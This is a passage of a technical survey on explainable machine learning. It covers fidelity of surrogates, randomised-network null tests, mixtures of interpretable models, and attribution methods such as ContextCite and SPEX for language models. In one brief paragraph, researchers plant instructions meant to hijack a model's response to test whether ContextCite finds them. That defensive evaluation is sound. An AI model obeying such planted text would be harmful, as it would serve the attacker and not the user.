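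Different kinds of explanation are even harder to compare, because some, such as local surrogates, make predictions and others, such as charts, don't. To compare them, Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turned four kinds of explanation into predictors and measured how well each reproduced the black box's outputs on unseen data.

Two of the methods already produce one curve per feature. A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows, for each value of a feature, the model's average output when every case is given that value and keeps its other values. Accumulated local effects (ALE) add up the changes in the model's output over narrow intervals of the feature, using only the cases in each interval, so they involve fewer impossible combinations of feature values.

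SHAP, which assigns Shapley values, and LIME explain one case at a time. Selbæk and Hammer took LIME's slope $\beta_{i,j}$ for feature $j$ near case $i$ and converted it into a contribution:

$$\phi_{i,j} = \beta_{i,j}\,(x_{i,j} - \bar{x}_j)$$

Here $x_{i,j}$ is the case's own value and $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's average. Shapley values are contributions already. For both methods, they grouped the cases into 20 bins by the value of the feature, averaged the contributions in each bin and joined the averages with straight lines. This gave SHAP and LIME a curve $c_j$ for each feature as well. The predictor for every method is then

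$$g(x) = \alpha_0 + \sum_{j} c_j(x_j)$$

where $\alpha_0$ only sets the overall level. To predict an applicant's risk, one reads each curve at her value and adds up the readings. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately fitted nothing else, because a flexible program that learned from the curves could recover information that the explanation didn't contain.

They used 13 real tables and nine artificial designs, and explained random forests, gradient-boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. The results below are averages over the real data. AUC is the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5. The middle column gives the results with one fitted multiplier allowed per curve.

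| Predictor | R² against the black box | R² with rescaled curves | AUC against true outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | – | – | 0.917 |
| Additive spline model, fitted directly | – | – | 0.900 |
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | 0.895 |
| PDP | 0.702 | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| Linear model, fitted directly | – | – | 0.883 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 | 0.870 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | 0.845 |

LIME scores low partly because its penalty on large coefficients makes its curves too flat, which is why rescaling helps it so much. The test also measures whether 300 local explanations together give a good global description, but LIME was designed only to describe the model near one input. Selbæk and Hammer ran LIME without bins, so the result is weak evidence of how the default software would perform.

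The ranking of the other methods depends on whether the features are related. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, the sum of the PDP curves is the best possible predictor of this additive form, and anything it misses must come from interactions. On the five artificial designs with independent features, SHAP was worse than PDP by 0.005. On the real tables, SHAP was better by 0.096 and won on 12 of 13. Related features distort PDP curves because the method queries the model on combinations that rarely occur. Rescaling can reveal this distortion. It gained almost nothing when features were independent, but raised R² by 59% for neural networks when the features had a correlation of 0.85. The same correlation produced a gain of only 4% for random forests, so the size of the gain can't be used to compare dependence across models.

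Selbæk and Hammer also relate their results to Rudin's case for readable models. Their spline model, which is interpretable and has one curve per feature, had an AUC 0.017 below the black box's. They conclude that the results count somewhat against Rudin, since a black box with explanations keeps its accuracy and the explanations convey nearly as much as the readable model would. The same results can also be read in Rudin's favor, because the spline model predicted outcomes better than anything rebuilt from an explanation, and its curves describe its own decisions exactly. SHAP's curves reached an AUC of 0.895 but missed about a fifth of the variation in the black box's outputs. A bank that used the spline model would give up 0.017 of AUC and get an exact account of each refusal. The gap could be larger or smaller on the bank's own data, since the black box's AUC of 0.917 is an average over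 four types of model. Selbæk and Hammer accept that measuring fidelity can't settle questions such as whether an applicant can contest a decision.

Some of Selbæk and Hammer's warnings concern the scoring itself. An engineer might predict an applicant's risk by averaging the SHAP totals of similar applicants. But SHAP values always add up to the model's output minus its average output, so this predictor only averages the model's outputs for similar people, and invented attributions with the same totals would score just as well. When Selbæk and Hammer converted probabilities to log-odds on a dataset where 60% of the predictions were saturated at the extremes, the PDP predictor's R² fell to −2.11 purely because of how they had cut off the infinite values. They also found that LIME's software stores a second copy of some coefficients with the signs reversed, and that reading the wrong copy inverts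 every explanation. They now guard against this by testing on a black box whose output is known to rise with one feature.

### Damaging an explanation on purpose

If a score measures the quality of an explanation, it should fall when the explanation is damaged. Selbæk and Hammer tested whether scores do this by adding noise to the curves, or by shuffling each curve's heights so that the effects kept their sizes but belonged to the wrong feature values. They measured how often each score ranked the intact explanation above the damaged one, with 0.5 being the rate expected by chance.

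| Score | Mild noise | Shuffled curves | Average over all damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.940 | 0.998 | 0.980 |
| R² of the rebuilt predictor | 0.932 | 0.995 | 0.967 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.957 | 0.956 | 0.958 |
| Infidelity | 0.757 | 0.347 | 0.738 |
| Sparseness | 0.368 | 0.291 | 0.346 |
| Complexity | 0.341 | 0.283 | 0.324 |

Faithfulness correlation, which is related to the deletion test, replaces random groups of features with their average values and checks whether the output changes most for the groups with the largest attributions. It did slightly better than the rebuilt predictor, though the difference could be due to chance. Infidelity makes small random changes to the input and compares the output changes implied by the explanation with the actual ones. It usually gave the shuffled curves better scores than the intact ones, which Selbæk and Hammer attribute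 to its reliance on the size of the effects.

Sparseness and complexity measure how far an explanation concentrates on a few features. Noise often inflates one feature at random, so damaged explanations looked more concentrated and scored better. Tuning an explainer for concise output alone could therefore make it worse. Max-sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. It did well here because noisy curves are jagged, but like any measure of stability, it can't show that an explanation is right. The experiment may also favour the rebuilt predictor, because the damage was to the same curves that this predictor uses.

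### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations of AI models need protection against similar false findings, and proposes running the same explanation method on copies of the model with randomised weights. If $T$ measures how well the explanation fits, the p-value with $B$ randomised copies is

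$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

where $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the result for the real model and $T_b$ the result for copy $b$. If none of 20 copies does as well as the real model, $\hat{p}$ is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The experiments used probes, which are small models trained to predict a property from a network's internal activations. Probes on BERT, a language model, predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT at any layer. When the probes predicted parts of speech, those on BERT outperformed those on the copies only at the middle layers. Much of the information was already present in the words, and random layers preserved it.

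The test has to be adapted slightly for surrogates. A randomised network still turns photographs into outputs, and a surrogate that closely imitates those outputs describes them correctly, so high fidelity on a random network isn't a false finding. It would be more worrying if the trained and randomised networks received nearly the same explanation, because the highlighted segments would then reflect the photograph or the segmentation rather than what the network had learned. The bank could run a version of this check by retraining its decision trees on shuffled repayment records and comparing the letters. An outsider who can only query the model has to shuffle the explanation instead, as Selbæk and Hammer did. That shows whether a score is sensitive to the explanation, but doesn't test whether the explanation reflects what the model learned.

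*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also defines the quality of an explanation as its expected error over a declared set of queries, and shows that several explanations can be perfect on the same set. In its example, two internal parts A and B both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. An explanation that mentions only A predicts every output correctly, and so does one that mentions only B. The two are equally short, so preferring the shorter one doesn't help. Setting one part directly distinguishes them. If A is set to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, but the explanation that mentions only B still predicts 0.

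When at least one explanation fits perfectly, removing queries can increase the number that do but never reduce it. An engineer who raises a fidelity score by dropping the test cases an explanation gets wrong therefore has weaker evidence for that explanation. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits equally well.

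## Dividing a black box among several simple models

If a weighted sum can't match the black box, an engineer can use several weighted sums, each covering some of the inputs, instead of a more flexible model. Suppose an extra year of account age lowers the predicted risk by 2 points for a bank's salaried applicants and raises it by 2 points for its self-employed ones, and the two groups are equally large. A single weighted sum gives account age a coefficient of about zero, which is wrong for every applicant. Fitting a separate sum to each group gives the correct coefficient for both. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, use the term "phantom populations" for this failure, in which a single model fits an average case that doesn't exist.

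LIME also produces many simple models, but it fits a new one for every input, so a bank with 10,000 applicants gets 10,000 explanations and no overview of the black box. The methods below are meant to cover all the inputs with a few simple models.

### One surrogate per region

Hall, Gill and colleagues (2017) describe K-LIME, part of a commercial product, in *Machine Learning Interpretability with H2O Driverless AI*. K-LIME sorts the training cases into $K$ clusters with K-means, an algorithm that finds $K$ centres and assigns each case to the nearest one. It then fits a linear surrogate to the black box's outputs in each cluster, using real cases instead of invented ones. The software chooses the $K$ that gives the highest R². A cluster with fewer than 20 members gets a surrogate fitted to the whole dataset.

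K-means groups cases only by their positions, so its clusters may be unrelated to where the black box changes its behaviour. In *Locally Interpretable Models and Effects based on Supervised Partitioning (LIME-SUP)*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2018), at the bank Wells Fargo, use the black box's outputs to divide the cases. The main version starts with one linear surrogate for all cases. It then tries possible cut-offs on the features, fits a separate linear surrogate on each side, and keeps the cut-off that reduces the error most. It repeats this within each part and stops where a linear surrogate already fits well. The result is a decision tree with a weighted sum in every leaf.

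They tested it on 50,000 simulated cases with six independent features. The log-odds of a positive outcome were

$$\tfrac12\bigl[\,x_1 + 3\max(0,\,x_2-1) + x_4x_5 + x_4x_6 - x_3^2\,\bigr] - 1$$

and the black box was a set of gradient-boosted trees trained on the outcomes. One linear surrogate reproduced about 27% of the variation in the black box's log-odds, and a tree with eight regions reproduced 83%. The first split was on $x_3$ near zero, because the squared term rises below zero and falls above it, which no single line can follow. The next splits were on $x_4$, whose sign determines whether $x_5$ and $x_6$ raise or lower the output. Hu and colleagues then ran both methods on two of the bank's own datasets. These are the R² values on test data, with the best of three versions of K-LIME:

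| Data | LIME-SUP | K-LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Personal loans | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Home loans | 0.975 | 0.962 |

The simulated data put K-LIME at a disadvantage because the features were drawn from independent normal distributions, so there were no clusters to find. Hu and colleagues also gave K-LIME the same number of regions as LIME-SUP, which makes the comparison of partitions fair but prevents K-LIME from using its own method to choose $K$. On the home loan data, both methods did so well that the choice between them hardly mattered.

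H2O's documentation, *MLI for Regular (Non-Time-Series) Experiments*, describes a version of LIME-SUP that uses the leaves of a surrogate decision tree as its regions and then fits a linear model in each. This is simpler, but an ordinary tree chooses its cut-offs to suit a constant prediction in each leaf, so it may split a linear effect of debt into four regions when a single line would fit.

### Condensing hundreds of local explanations

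The bank may already have many local explanations, which it could combine into a short global one. GLocalX, by Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021), does this with rules such as those LORE produces. It measures how similar two sets of rules are by the cases they cover. If one rule covers 40 applicants, another covers 50, and 30 applicants satisfy both, then 60 satisfy at least one, and the similarity is 30/60, or 0.5. GLocalX merges the most similar pair and keeps the result only if it does at least as well on the Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalises both errors and length. When no merge passes, it stops and discards the rules with the lowest fidelity. Setzu and colleagues hope that the final rules can sometimes replace the black box.

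*CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) requires less from the local explainer, which only has to indicate the features that mattered for each case. An engineer can therefore swap one local explainer for another, as in the modular explainers described earlier. The algorithm looks for combinations of features that recur across many explanations and builds global rules from them. The researchers report finding suitable rules for nearly all of 700 black boxes trained on 14 datasets.

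Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *ExplainReduce*, don't merge anything. They pick a few of the existing local models to stand for all the others, after noticing that the surrogate fitted for one case often works nearly as well for many more. Their program first computes the error of every local model on every case. In one version, it then looks for the $k$ models with the highest coverage:

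$$C(S,\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\Bigl\{\,j : \min_{i \in S} \ell\bigl(g_i(x_j), f(x_j)\bigr) \le \varepsilon \Bigr\}$$

Here $S$ is the chosen set, $\ell$ is the error of model $g_i$ on case $x_j$, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error the engineer will accept. A case is covered if at least one chosen model has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on it. Checking every set would take too long, so the program adds one model at a time, always the one that covers the most new cases. With five models, this method always achieves at least 67% of the best possible coverage, and in the experiments it came close to the best. Other versions minimise the average error, or balance error against coverage.

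Across 12 datasets, five models often matched the black box on new cases as closely as 500 local explanations did. On one classification task, the method took seconds, while GLocalX took hundreds or thousands of seconds. *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020) warns that local and global explanations can be inconsistent when separate models supply them. If the bank writes its letters from the same five models that it shows the regulator, the two accounts can't contradict each other.

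However, a set of models can have full coverage and explain nothing. Suppose five models ignore the applicant and always predict a risk of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, respectively. Every possible output is within 10 points of one of these predictions, so coverage at that tolerance is 100%. This happens because taking the minimum in the formula amounts to choosing the best model when the black box's answer is already known. In a fair test, the model has to be chosen first, as Seppäläinen and colleagues do when they measure error on new cases.

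### Taking experts out of a network

All these methods leave the black box unchanged. *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2023) presents Route, Interpret, Repeat, a method that moves most of a trained image network's work into simple models. It needs access to the network's internals.

The method first extracts concepts, such as "grey legs" or "solid belly pattern", from the network's internal representation of an image. Where people have labelled the images with concepts, a small classifier learns to predict the labels from that representation. Otherwise, the method learns each concept from a separate set of images with and without it. Ghosh and colleagues keep only the concepts that can be detected with a score of at least 0.7 on validation data. The simple models take only these concepts as input, not the pixels.

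Each cycle trains a selector and an expert together. The selector is a small neural network that reads the concepts and returns a number between 0 and 1. Images that score at least 0.5 go to the expert, a simple model that imitates the current black box and states logical rules. In cycle $k$, the two minimise

$$\frac{1}{\zeta(\pi^k)}\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell\bigl(f^{k-1}(x_j),\, g^k(c_j)\bigr)\;\pi^k(c_j)\prod_{i=1}^{k-1}\bigl(1-\pi^i(c_j)\bigr) \quad\text{with}\quad \zeta(\pi^k) \ge \tau^k$$

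Here $f^{k-1}$ is the current black box, $g^k$ the new expert, $c_j$ the concepts of image $x_j$, and $\pi^k$ the selector. The product is the probability that all earlier selectors rejected the image. If three selectors return 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, the image has a weight of 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.34, in the third expert's training. The expert's coverage $\zeta$ is the average selector score, and it must reach a target $\tau$, such as 20%, because otherwise the selector could keep the error low by accepting only a few easy images.

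The method then subtracts the expert's outputs from those of the current black box and retrains the network's last layers to reproduce the difference, concentrating on images that no expert covers yet. This residual network becomes the black box for the next cycle. The cycles stop when the experts cover at least 90% of the images or the residual's accuracy falls below 70%.

For one species of warbler, the experts used different concepts for different photographs. One used a solid belly pattern, another a multicoloured back and a third grey legs. A single rule model used the same concepts for every warbler.

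Ghosh and colleagues ran the method on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, two collections of skin-lesion images, and 220,763 chest X-rays that may show fluid around the lungs. They compared it with concept-bottleneck models, which predict concepts first and then predict the label from the concepts. The table uses versions of these models that produce logical rules in the same way as the experts, so the main difference is the number of rule models. Scores are accuracy for birds and animals and AUC for the medical images. "From scratch" is a concept-bottleneck model built to be readable, and "post-hoc" is one built on the trained network's representation. The next column adds a residual network to the post-hoc model.

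| Images and network | Original network | From scratch | Post-hoc | Post-hoc with residual | Experts only (coverage) | Experts with residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.86 (90%) | 0.84 |
| Birds, transformer | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 (95%) | 0.90 |
| Animals, ResNet | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.87 (91%) | 0.86 |
| Animals, transformer | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 (94%) | 0.94 |
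| Skin lesions, first set | 0.96 | – | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 (90%) | 0.92 |
| Skin lesions, second set | 0.85 | – | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.84 (94%) | 0.82 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.87 (98%) | 0.86 |

The experts' scores are within a few points of the original network's, but they leave out the images the experts declined, which are the hard ones. In the first row, the experts were right on 86% of the images they took, and the whole system was right on 84%, so the residual must have been right on only about two thirds of the remaining tenth. The original network also did badly on those images. If it too was right on about two thirds of them, it was right on about 90% of the others, and the experts lost about 4 points on the images they took, rather than the 2 points between their score and the network's overall score.

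The fairest comparison is between the two systems that have a residual and answer for every image. The system with a single rule model did as well as or slightly better than the one with several experts in every row. But its residual contributes to every prediction, so its rules never fully explain one. In the system with several experts, the rules alone decide at least 90% of cases.

This method partly replaces the black box, because when an expert takes an image, the system gives the expert's answer instead of the original network's. A hospital that used the mixture would get rules for most of its decisions but lose some accuracy. If the hospital instead kept the original network and used the experts' rules to explain it, the table would be poor evidence that the explanations were faithful, because it compares every model with the correct labels and not with the original network.

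There is better evidence that the rules can reflect what the network does. Ghosh and colleagues trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds on photographs in which the background usually matched the bird. It was right on 96% of waterbirds pictured on water but only 67% of those pictured on land. When it mistook one waterbird for a landbird, the rule for that prediction included "forest". They used this finding to retrain the network with the background information removed, and a mixture taken from the new network scored between 89% and 91% on waterbirds in both settings. But reading a concept from a network's representation doesn't prove that the network uses it, as the probes on randomised copies of BERT showed. Ghosh and colleagues accept that their concepts may not cause the predictions.

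The last residual leaves between 2% and 10% of the test images without rules. If a bank used a similar method, the applicants left without rules would tend to be those the model most often gets wrong, who have the most reason to ask for an explanation.

### The router

Every method in this section needs a router, a procedure that decides which simple model applies to an input. A complete explanation includes the router's decision. For example, if a bank used the simple model for self-employed applicants, telling an applicant "Your debt counted against you" is incomplete if the applicant doesn't know why that model was used.

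| Method | How an input reaches its simple model |
|---|---|
| K-LIME | nearest of $K$ cluster centres |
| LIME-SUP | a few cut-offs on named features |
| GLocalX | the conditions of the rules themselves |
| ExplainReduce | the model assigned to the most similar training case |
| Route, Interpret, Repeat | a series of small neural networks |

LIME-SUP's router is the easiest to explain in a letter to an applicant, because the applicant can recognise a group described as "debt over 40% and account under three years". They couldn't recognise the group "nearest to centre 5", since the distance depends on all the features at once. In Route, Interpret, Repeat, an image reaches the sixth expert only after five neural networks, the selectors, have passed it on, and the sixth expert's rule doesn't explain why they did. An engineer could fit a small decision tree to the selectors, but the tree would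 be another surrogate, and its fidelity would also need to be measured.

A router can also pick the wrong model. Seppäläinen and colleagues found that, on census data about who earns more than $50,000, the full set of local models had a lower error than a single linear surrogate on the training cases but a higher error on new people. The program could assign each training case the model that best matched the black box, but it gave each new person the model of the most similar training case. This suggests that the set often contained a suitable model that the router failed to pick, although some local models may also have fitted their own cases too closely.

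The bank can measure this loss by scoring its surrogates twice on new applicants, once with the router's choice and once with the best choice in hindsight. A large gap means that the router needs improvement, or that lucky matches like those of the five constant models inflate the hindsight score.

### Neighbours on opposite sides of a border

Two applicants whose incomes differ by a pound can fall into different regions and get different letters. This is correct if the model really changes at the border between the regions, but that border may exist only in the explainer.

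In Hu and colleagues' simulation, $x_3$ enters the formula only as $-\tfrac12x_3^2$, so a small change in $x_3$ has almost no effect near zero. If the black box followed the formula exactly, a line fitted to the cases below zero would have a slope of about +1.1, and one fitted to the cases above zero a slope of about −1.1. Although these two surrogates describe their regions well on average, they would mislead people near zero. A person just below zero would conclude that raising $x_3$ increases her score considerably, and a person just above zero that raising it lowers hers by as much.

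A stability score may not reveal the problem. Seppäläinen and colleagues compute one by measuring the error of a case's assigned model on the five most similar cases. The two lines in this example meet at zero, so they predict nearly the same outputs close to the border, and the score would barely reflect that their slopes have opposite signs. Comparing the coefficients on the two sides would show this. Yao and colleagues propose routing stability as a separate measure for models that adapt to their inputs.

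The bank could check an applicant near a border by querying the model at a few points on both sides. It could also average the two surrogates, weighting each by how close the applicant is to its region. In the example, this gives the correct slope of zero at the border. But each applicant near a border would then get her own blend, so the bank would no longer have a short list of explanations to publish.

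Rules can also conflict when two with opposite outcomes cover the same applicant. In their tests of rule sets, Seppäläinen and colleagues followed the GLocalX paper and used the most accurate rule that applied. A rejection letter quoting only that rule would leave out the one that pointed to approval.

### Counting all the parts

The surrogate in the simulation has eight regions, each with six coefficients and an intercept. Including the seven cut-offs that separate the regions, it contains 63 numbers, while a single weighted sum would contain seven. The formula behind the data has about six, so a surrogate with the right curved terms and interactions would have been far shorter than this set of linear models. Hu and colleagues note that splitting only approximates such effects, and that an engineer can instead add simple interactions and squared terms to the local models.

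How much this size matters depends on the reader. An applicant needs only the three cut-offs that lead to her region and the seven numbers in it. An auditor who wants to know whether the bank treats two groups alike has to read all 63. For the personal loans, with 24 features and a tree up to four levels deep, the total could reach 400 numbers, not counting the cut-offs, though Hu and colleagues used Lasso to set some of them to zero. Route, Interpret, Repeat shortens the rule for each image separately, dropping concepts as long as the expert's prediction for that image stays the same. One expert can therefore produce many different rules, with no fixed list to read.

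The trade-off between complexity, fidelity and coverage therefore remains when the inputs are divided. The complexity is now in the number of parts and in the router, so reporting only the size of each surrogate leaves it out. Rudin's argument applies to all the parts taken together, just as it does to a single surrogate.

Adding regions usually raises fidelity on the cases used for fitting, until every case has its own region. Choosing the $K$ with the highest R², as K-LIME does, can therefore produce too many clusters unless the engineer computes R² on new cases. In Seppäläinen and colleagues' experiments, the error on new cases fell quickly as they added models, then levelled off after about five.

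## Explaining language models with the same components

A surrogate has to imitate a number, such as a probability of default, but a large language model returns text. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each using probabilities it computes from all the preceding text. Suzuki and Wang's theorem gives reason to doubt that any short explanation could cover everything such a model does, so the methods below explain one answer to one prompt. They use LIME's components and add a step that turns the answer into a number.

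Suppose the bank gives a language model the applicant's 100-sentence file and asks for a recommendation. The model writes "Refuse, because she has missed two payments." An explainer can give each sentence a switch, remove random sentences from copies of the file, and measure how the model's response changes. The switches could also stand for words, or for whole documents if a search program supplied several. Using larger units takes fewer queries but can't show which part of a unit mattered.

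### Turning an answer into a number

One common choice is the probability of the original answer. The explainer doesn't ask the model to write anything new. It attaches the original answer to each altered file and multiplies the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens:

$$f(v) = \prod_i p(r_i \mid C_v, Q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

Here $v$ is the row of switches, $C_v$ is the file without the switched-off sentences, $Q$ is the question and $r_i$ is the $i$-th token of the original answer. The model can compute all these probabilities in one pass, whereas generating a new answer takes one pass per token.

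The explainer can instead compare the probabilities of two possible answers, or let the model answer again and measure how much the text changes. These measures explain different things. Suppose that without the sentence about missed payments, the model would write "Refuse, because her debt is too high."

| Number to imitate | Effect of removing the sentence | What the surrogate explains |
|---|---|---|
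| Probability of the original answer | large fall | why the model gave this answer in these words |
| Log-odds of "refuse" against "approve" | almost none | why it recommended refusal |
| Distance between the old and new answers | moderate rise | what changes the text |

An applicant who wants approval needs the log-odds, while an auditor tracing the source of the stated reason needs the probability of the original answer.

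A distance rises whether the new recommendation is harsher or milder, so it doesn't show the direction of the change. It is also usually above zero even when nothing has been removed, because the model picks tokens at random and rarely writes the same answer twice. But it can be computed from the model's text alone, while the other two numbers require probabilities that a provider may not release.

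The scale of the number also matters, because an interaction between two sentences can disappear when the engineer changes the scale. Suppose the original answer has a probability of 5%, which falls to 0.5% without the sentence about debt, 1% without the one about income, and 0.1% without both. A weighted sum can't fit these four probabilities exactly, but it can fit their logarithms exactly, because removing the debt sentence always divides the probability by 10 and removing the income sentence always divides it by 5.

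### Tracing a statement to its sources

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses a sparse weighted sum to find the sentences that led a model to make a statement. It removes each sentence with a probability of one half, computes the probability $p$ of the original statement, and converts it to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. It then fits the surrogate to these log-odds with Lasso. A user can also select part of an answer, such as "because she has missed two payments". ContextCite then keeps the preceding word, "Refuse," fixed and explains only the selected words.

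In one example, a model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and ContextCite needed only 32 altered copies of the text. Ordinary least squares could not have determined 98 coefficients from 32 results, but Lasso could find a good fit because only two sentences mattered much. The effect of removing both was close to the sum of the effects of removing each one, so a weighted sum was enough.

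Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two language models, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets of questions and news summaries. They removed the top-ranked sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the statement fell. They also removed random sets of sentences and calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects. With 32 copies, ContextCite matched or outperformed the alternatives, which included removing one sentence at a time and using attention weights. Attention weights did nearly as well as ContextCite on one model but poorly on the other. Rank correlation is a weaker test than R², because a surrogate that predicted half of each actual effect would still score perfectly.

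A test with a known cause gives stronger evidence. The researchers planted instructions in the text meant to take over the model's response, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. This is a relatively easy case because one passage has a very large effect. The test also shows how ContextCite differs from citations a model writes itself. A citation should support a statement, while ContextCite tries to identify the text that caused it, which may be a sentence the model misread.

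ContextCite has no kernel, so its neighbourhood includes every subset of the sentences. A typical copy of the applicant's file keeps only about 50 of its 100 sentences. Removing so many sentences helps when two state the same fact, because removing either alone changes nothing, but some copies lack both. It is a drawback when an answer needs three sentences together, since only about 4 of 32 copies contain all three.

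The bank could save money by running the altered files through a smaller language model. But *AttriBoT* (2024), which studies low-compute ways to estimate the effect of removing each source, found that smaller stand-in models gave attributions that were less faithful to those of the target model.

### Measuring the distance between answers

SMILE is a variant of LIME that uses statistical distances. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) extends it to models that write text or edit images on instruction. The extended method, gSMILE, drops words from the prompt, runs the model again and measures the change in output. For text, it uses the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least movement needed to turn one set of word embeddings into another. For images, it compares embeddings from a separate vision network. The kernel and the weighted sum then work as in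 LIME, with the sum predicting the change in output.

gSMILE could damage its explanations by discarding altered prompts whose change in output is not statistically significant. Suppose that, for the thesis's instruction "Transform the weather to make it snowing", only removing "snowing" changes the picture. If gSMILE discards every prompt that left the picture unchanged, all the remaining prompts lack "snowing". The regression then can't estimate that word's effect, because its presence never varies. The unchanged pictures are evidence about which words don't matter, so an engineer should keep them.

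Dehghani evaluates fidelity with R² and several error measures, using 30 altered prompts to compare distance measures and 60 to compare running times. These are small samples for a fidelity score. A linear surrogate with seven words as inputs, fitted to 30 results of pure noise, has an expected R² of 0.24 on those results, so the score should come from prompts that weren't used to fit the surrogate. The instruction has only 128 possible subsets of words, so the engineer could run them all.

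A later method in the family, *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026), uses a different simple model, boosted trees, to imitate how strongly a system detects visual concepts in photographs of the retina. The reported R² is up to 0.85. This shows that the simple model can be exchanged, but the result doesn't carry over to prompts.

### Finding interactions among hundreds of words

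The film review "Her acting never fails to impress" is positive, but hiding "never" makes it negative. A list of separate word weights makes both "never" and "fails" look positive, as LIME's chart did with "not" and "bad". Adding a term for every possible group of words would solve this for a short sentence, but 100 features form about 79 million groups of up to five features.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, search for the few groups that matter without listing them all. Their surrogate is

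$$\hat f(m) = \sum_{k \in \mathcal{K}} \hat F(k)\,(-1)^{\langle m, k\rangle}$$

Here $m$ is the row of switches, $k$ marks a group of features, $\langle m,k\rangle$ counts how many features in the group are on, and $\hat F(k)$ is the group's coefficient. $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of groups that the search has found. Switching any one feature in a group changes the sign of that group's term. The parity of ten features, which no small decision tree could fit, therefore needs only a constant and one term. SPEX would probably still miss it, because its default settings are meant for groups of up to about five features.

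SPEX first queries the model on structured sets of masks that add many coefficients together into a few hundred totals. If most coefficients are near zero, many totals contain only one large coefficient. To identify that coefficient's group of features, SPEX flips selected features in every mask and repeats the queries. Flipping a single feature reverses the sign of the total only if that feature belongs to the group, so testing 1,000 features one at a time would take 1,000 flips. SPEX needs only about 50 because it flips features in patterns taken from an error-correcting code, which also tolerates some noise from the smaller coefficients.

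Going from 100 features to 1,000 raises the number of queries by only about half, but the method already needs roughly 20,000 queries for 100 features. It can also fail if many interactions matter.

Kang and colleagues measured R² on 10,000 random masks for each input. They call this score faithfulness, but it is fidelity in the narrow sense. On film reviews and two question-answering tasks, SPEX reproduced the outputs up to 20% better than methods that score features separately. They also used SPEX to examine why GPT-4o mini chose the wrong answer 92.1% of the time on a harmless version of the trolley problem, where the trolley is moving away from the people. The explanation showed that the two uses of "trolley" combined with "pulling" and "lever" to push the model towards that answer, which suggests that it was responding to the famous version. Rewriting the puzzle without those words could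 test this.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a pattern in the interactions to reduce the number of queries. When a large term involved three features, the terms for pairs of those features were usually large too. In 20 examples from each of two tasks, over 80% of the groups made by dropping one feature from a large group were also among the largest. The form in which SPEX writes interactions makes this less surprising. If an answer requires three sentences together, that requirement becomes eight terms of equal size, one for every subset of the three.

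ProxySPEX fits gradient-boosted trees to the model's outputs on random masks, converts the trees into the same kind of sum that SPEX uses, and keeps the largest terms. It matched SPEX's fidelity with about a tenth of the queries on a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. Across four datasets, its fidelity was about 15% to 25% higher than that of a sparse linear surrogate, which stopped improving as the number of queries grew. Because ProxySPEX also has to fit the trees, its speedup over SPEX was smaller than the reduction in queries, about threefold for a small language model and fivefold for a larger image-and-text model.

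The trees do badly when a group of inputs interacts strongly but its smaller subgroups do not, as in exclusive-or. ProxySPEX also needs about 200 terms to keep the trees' fidelity on two of the tasks, far more than an applicant would read. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) likewise found that the top 3% to 5% of interactions nearly reproduce a language model's outputs on masked prompts. With ten switches there are 1,024 possible groups, so 5% is still 51 terms.

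High fidelity on random masks is also weak evidence of high fidelity on ordinary prompts. People don't normally write 300-word reviews with half the words hidden, and a surrogate could do well on such texts but badly on the review with one word changed. The choice of masks affects comparisons between explanation methods too. Butler and colleagues report that SHAP can have a negative R² in this test, but Shapley values give most weight to prompts that are nearly complete or nearly empty, which random masking almost never produces.

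SPEX was also tested against human judgement, and it recovered sentences that annotators had marked as necessary for an answer. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotators supplied a flat list, whereas SPEX returns interactions. Another problem is that the list records what a person would need to answer, and the model may have used something else, so agreement with the list is evidence that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful.

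Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, developed a successor called ProxySHAP. It estimates interaction values, which extend Shapley values to groups of features, by splitting them into two parts:

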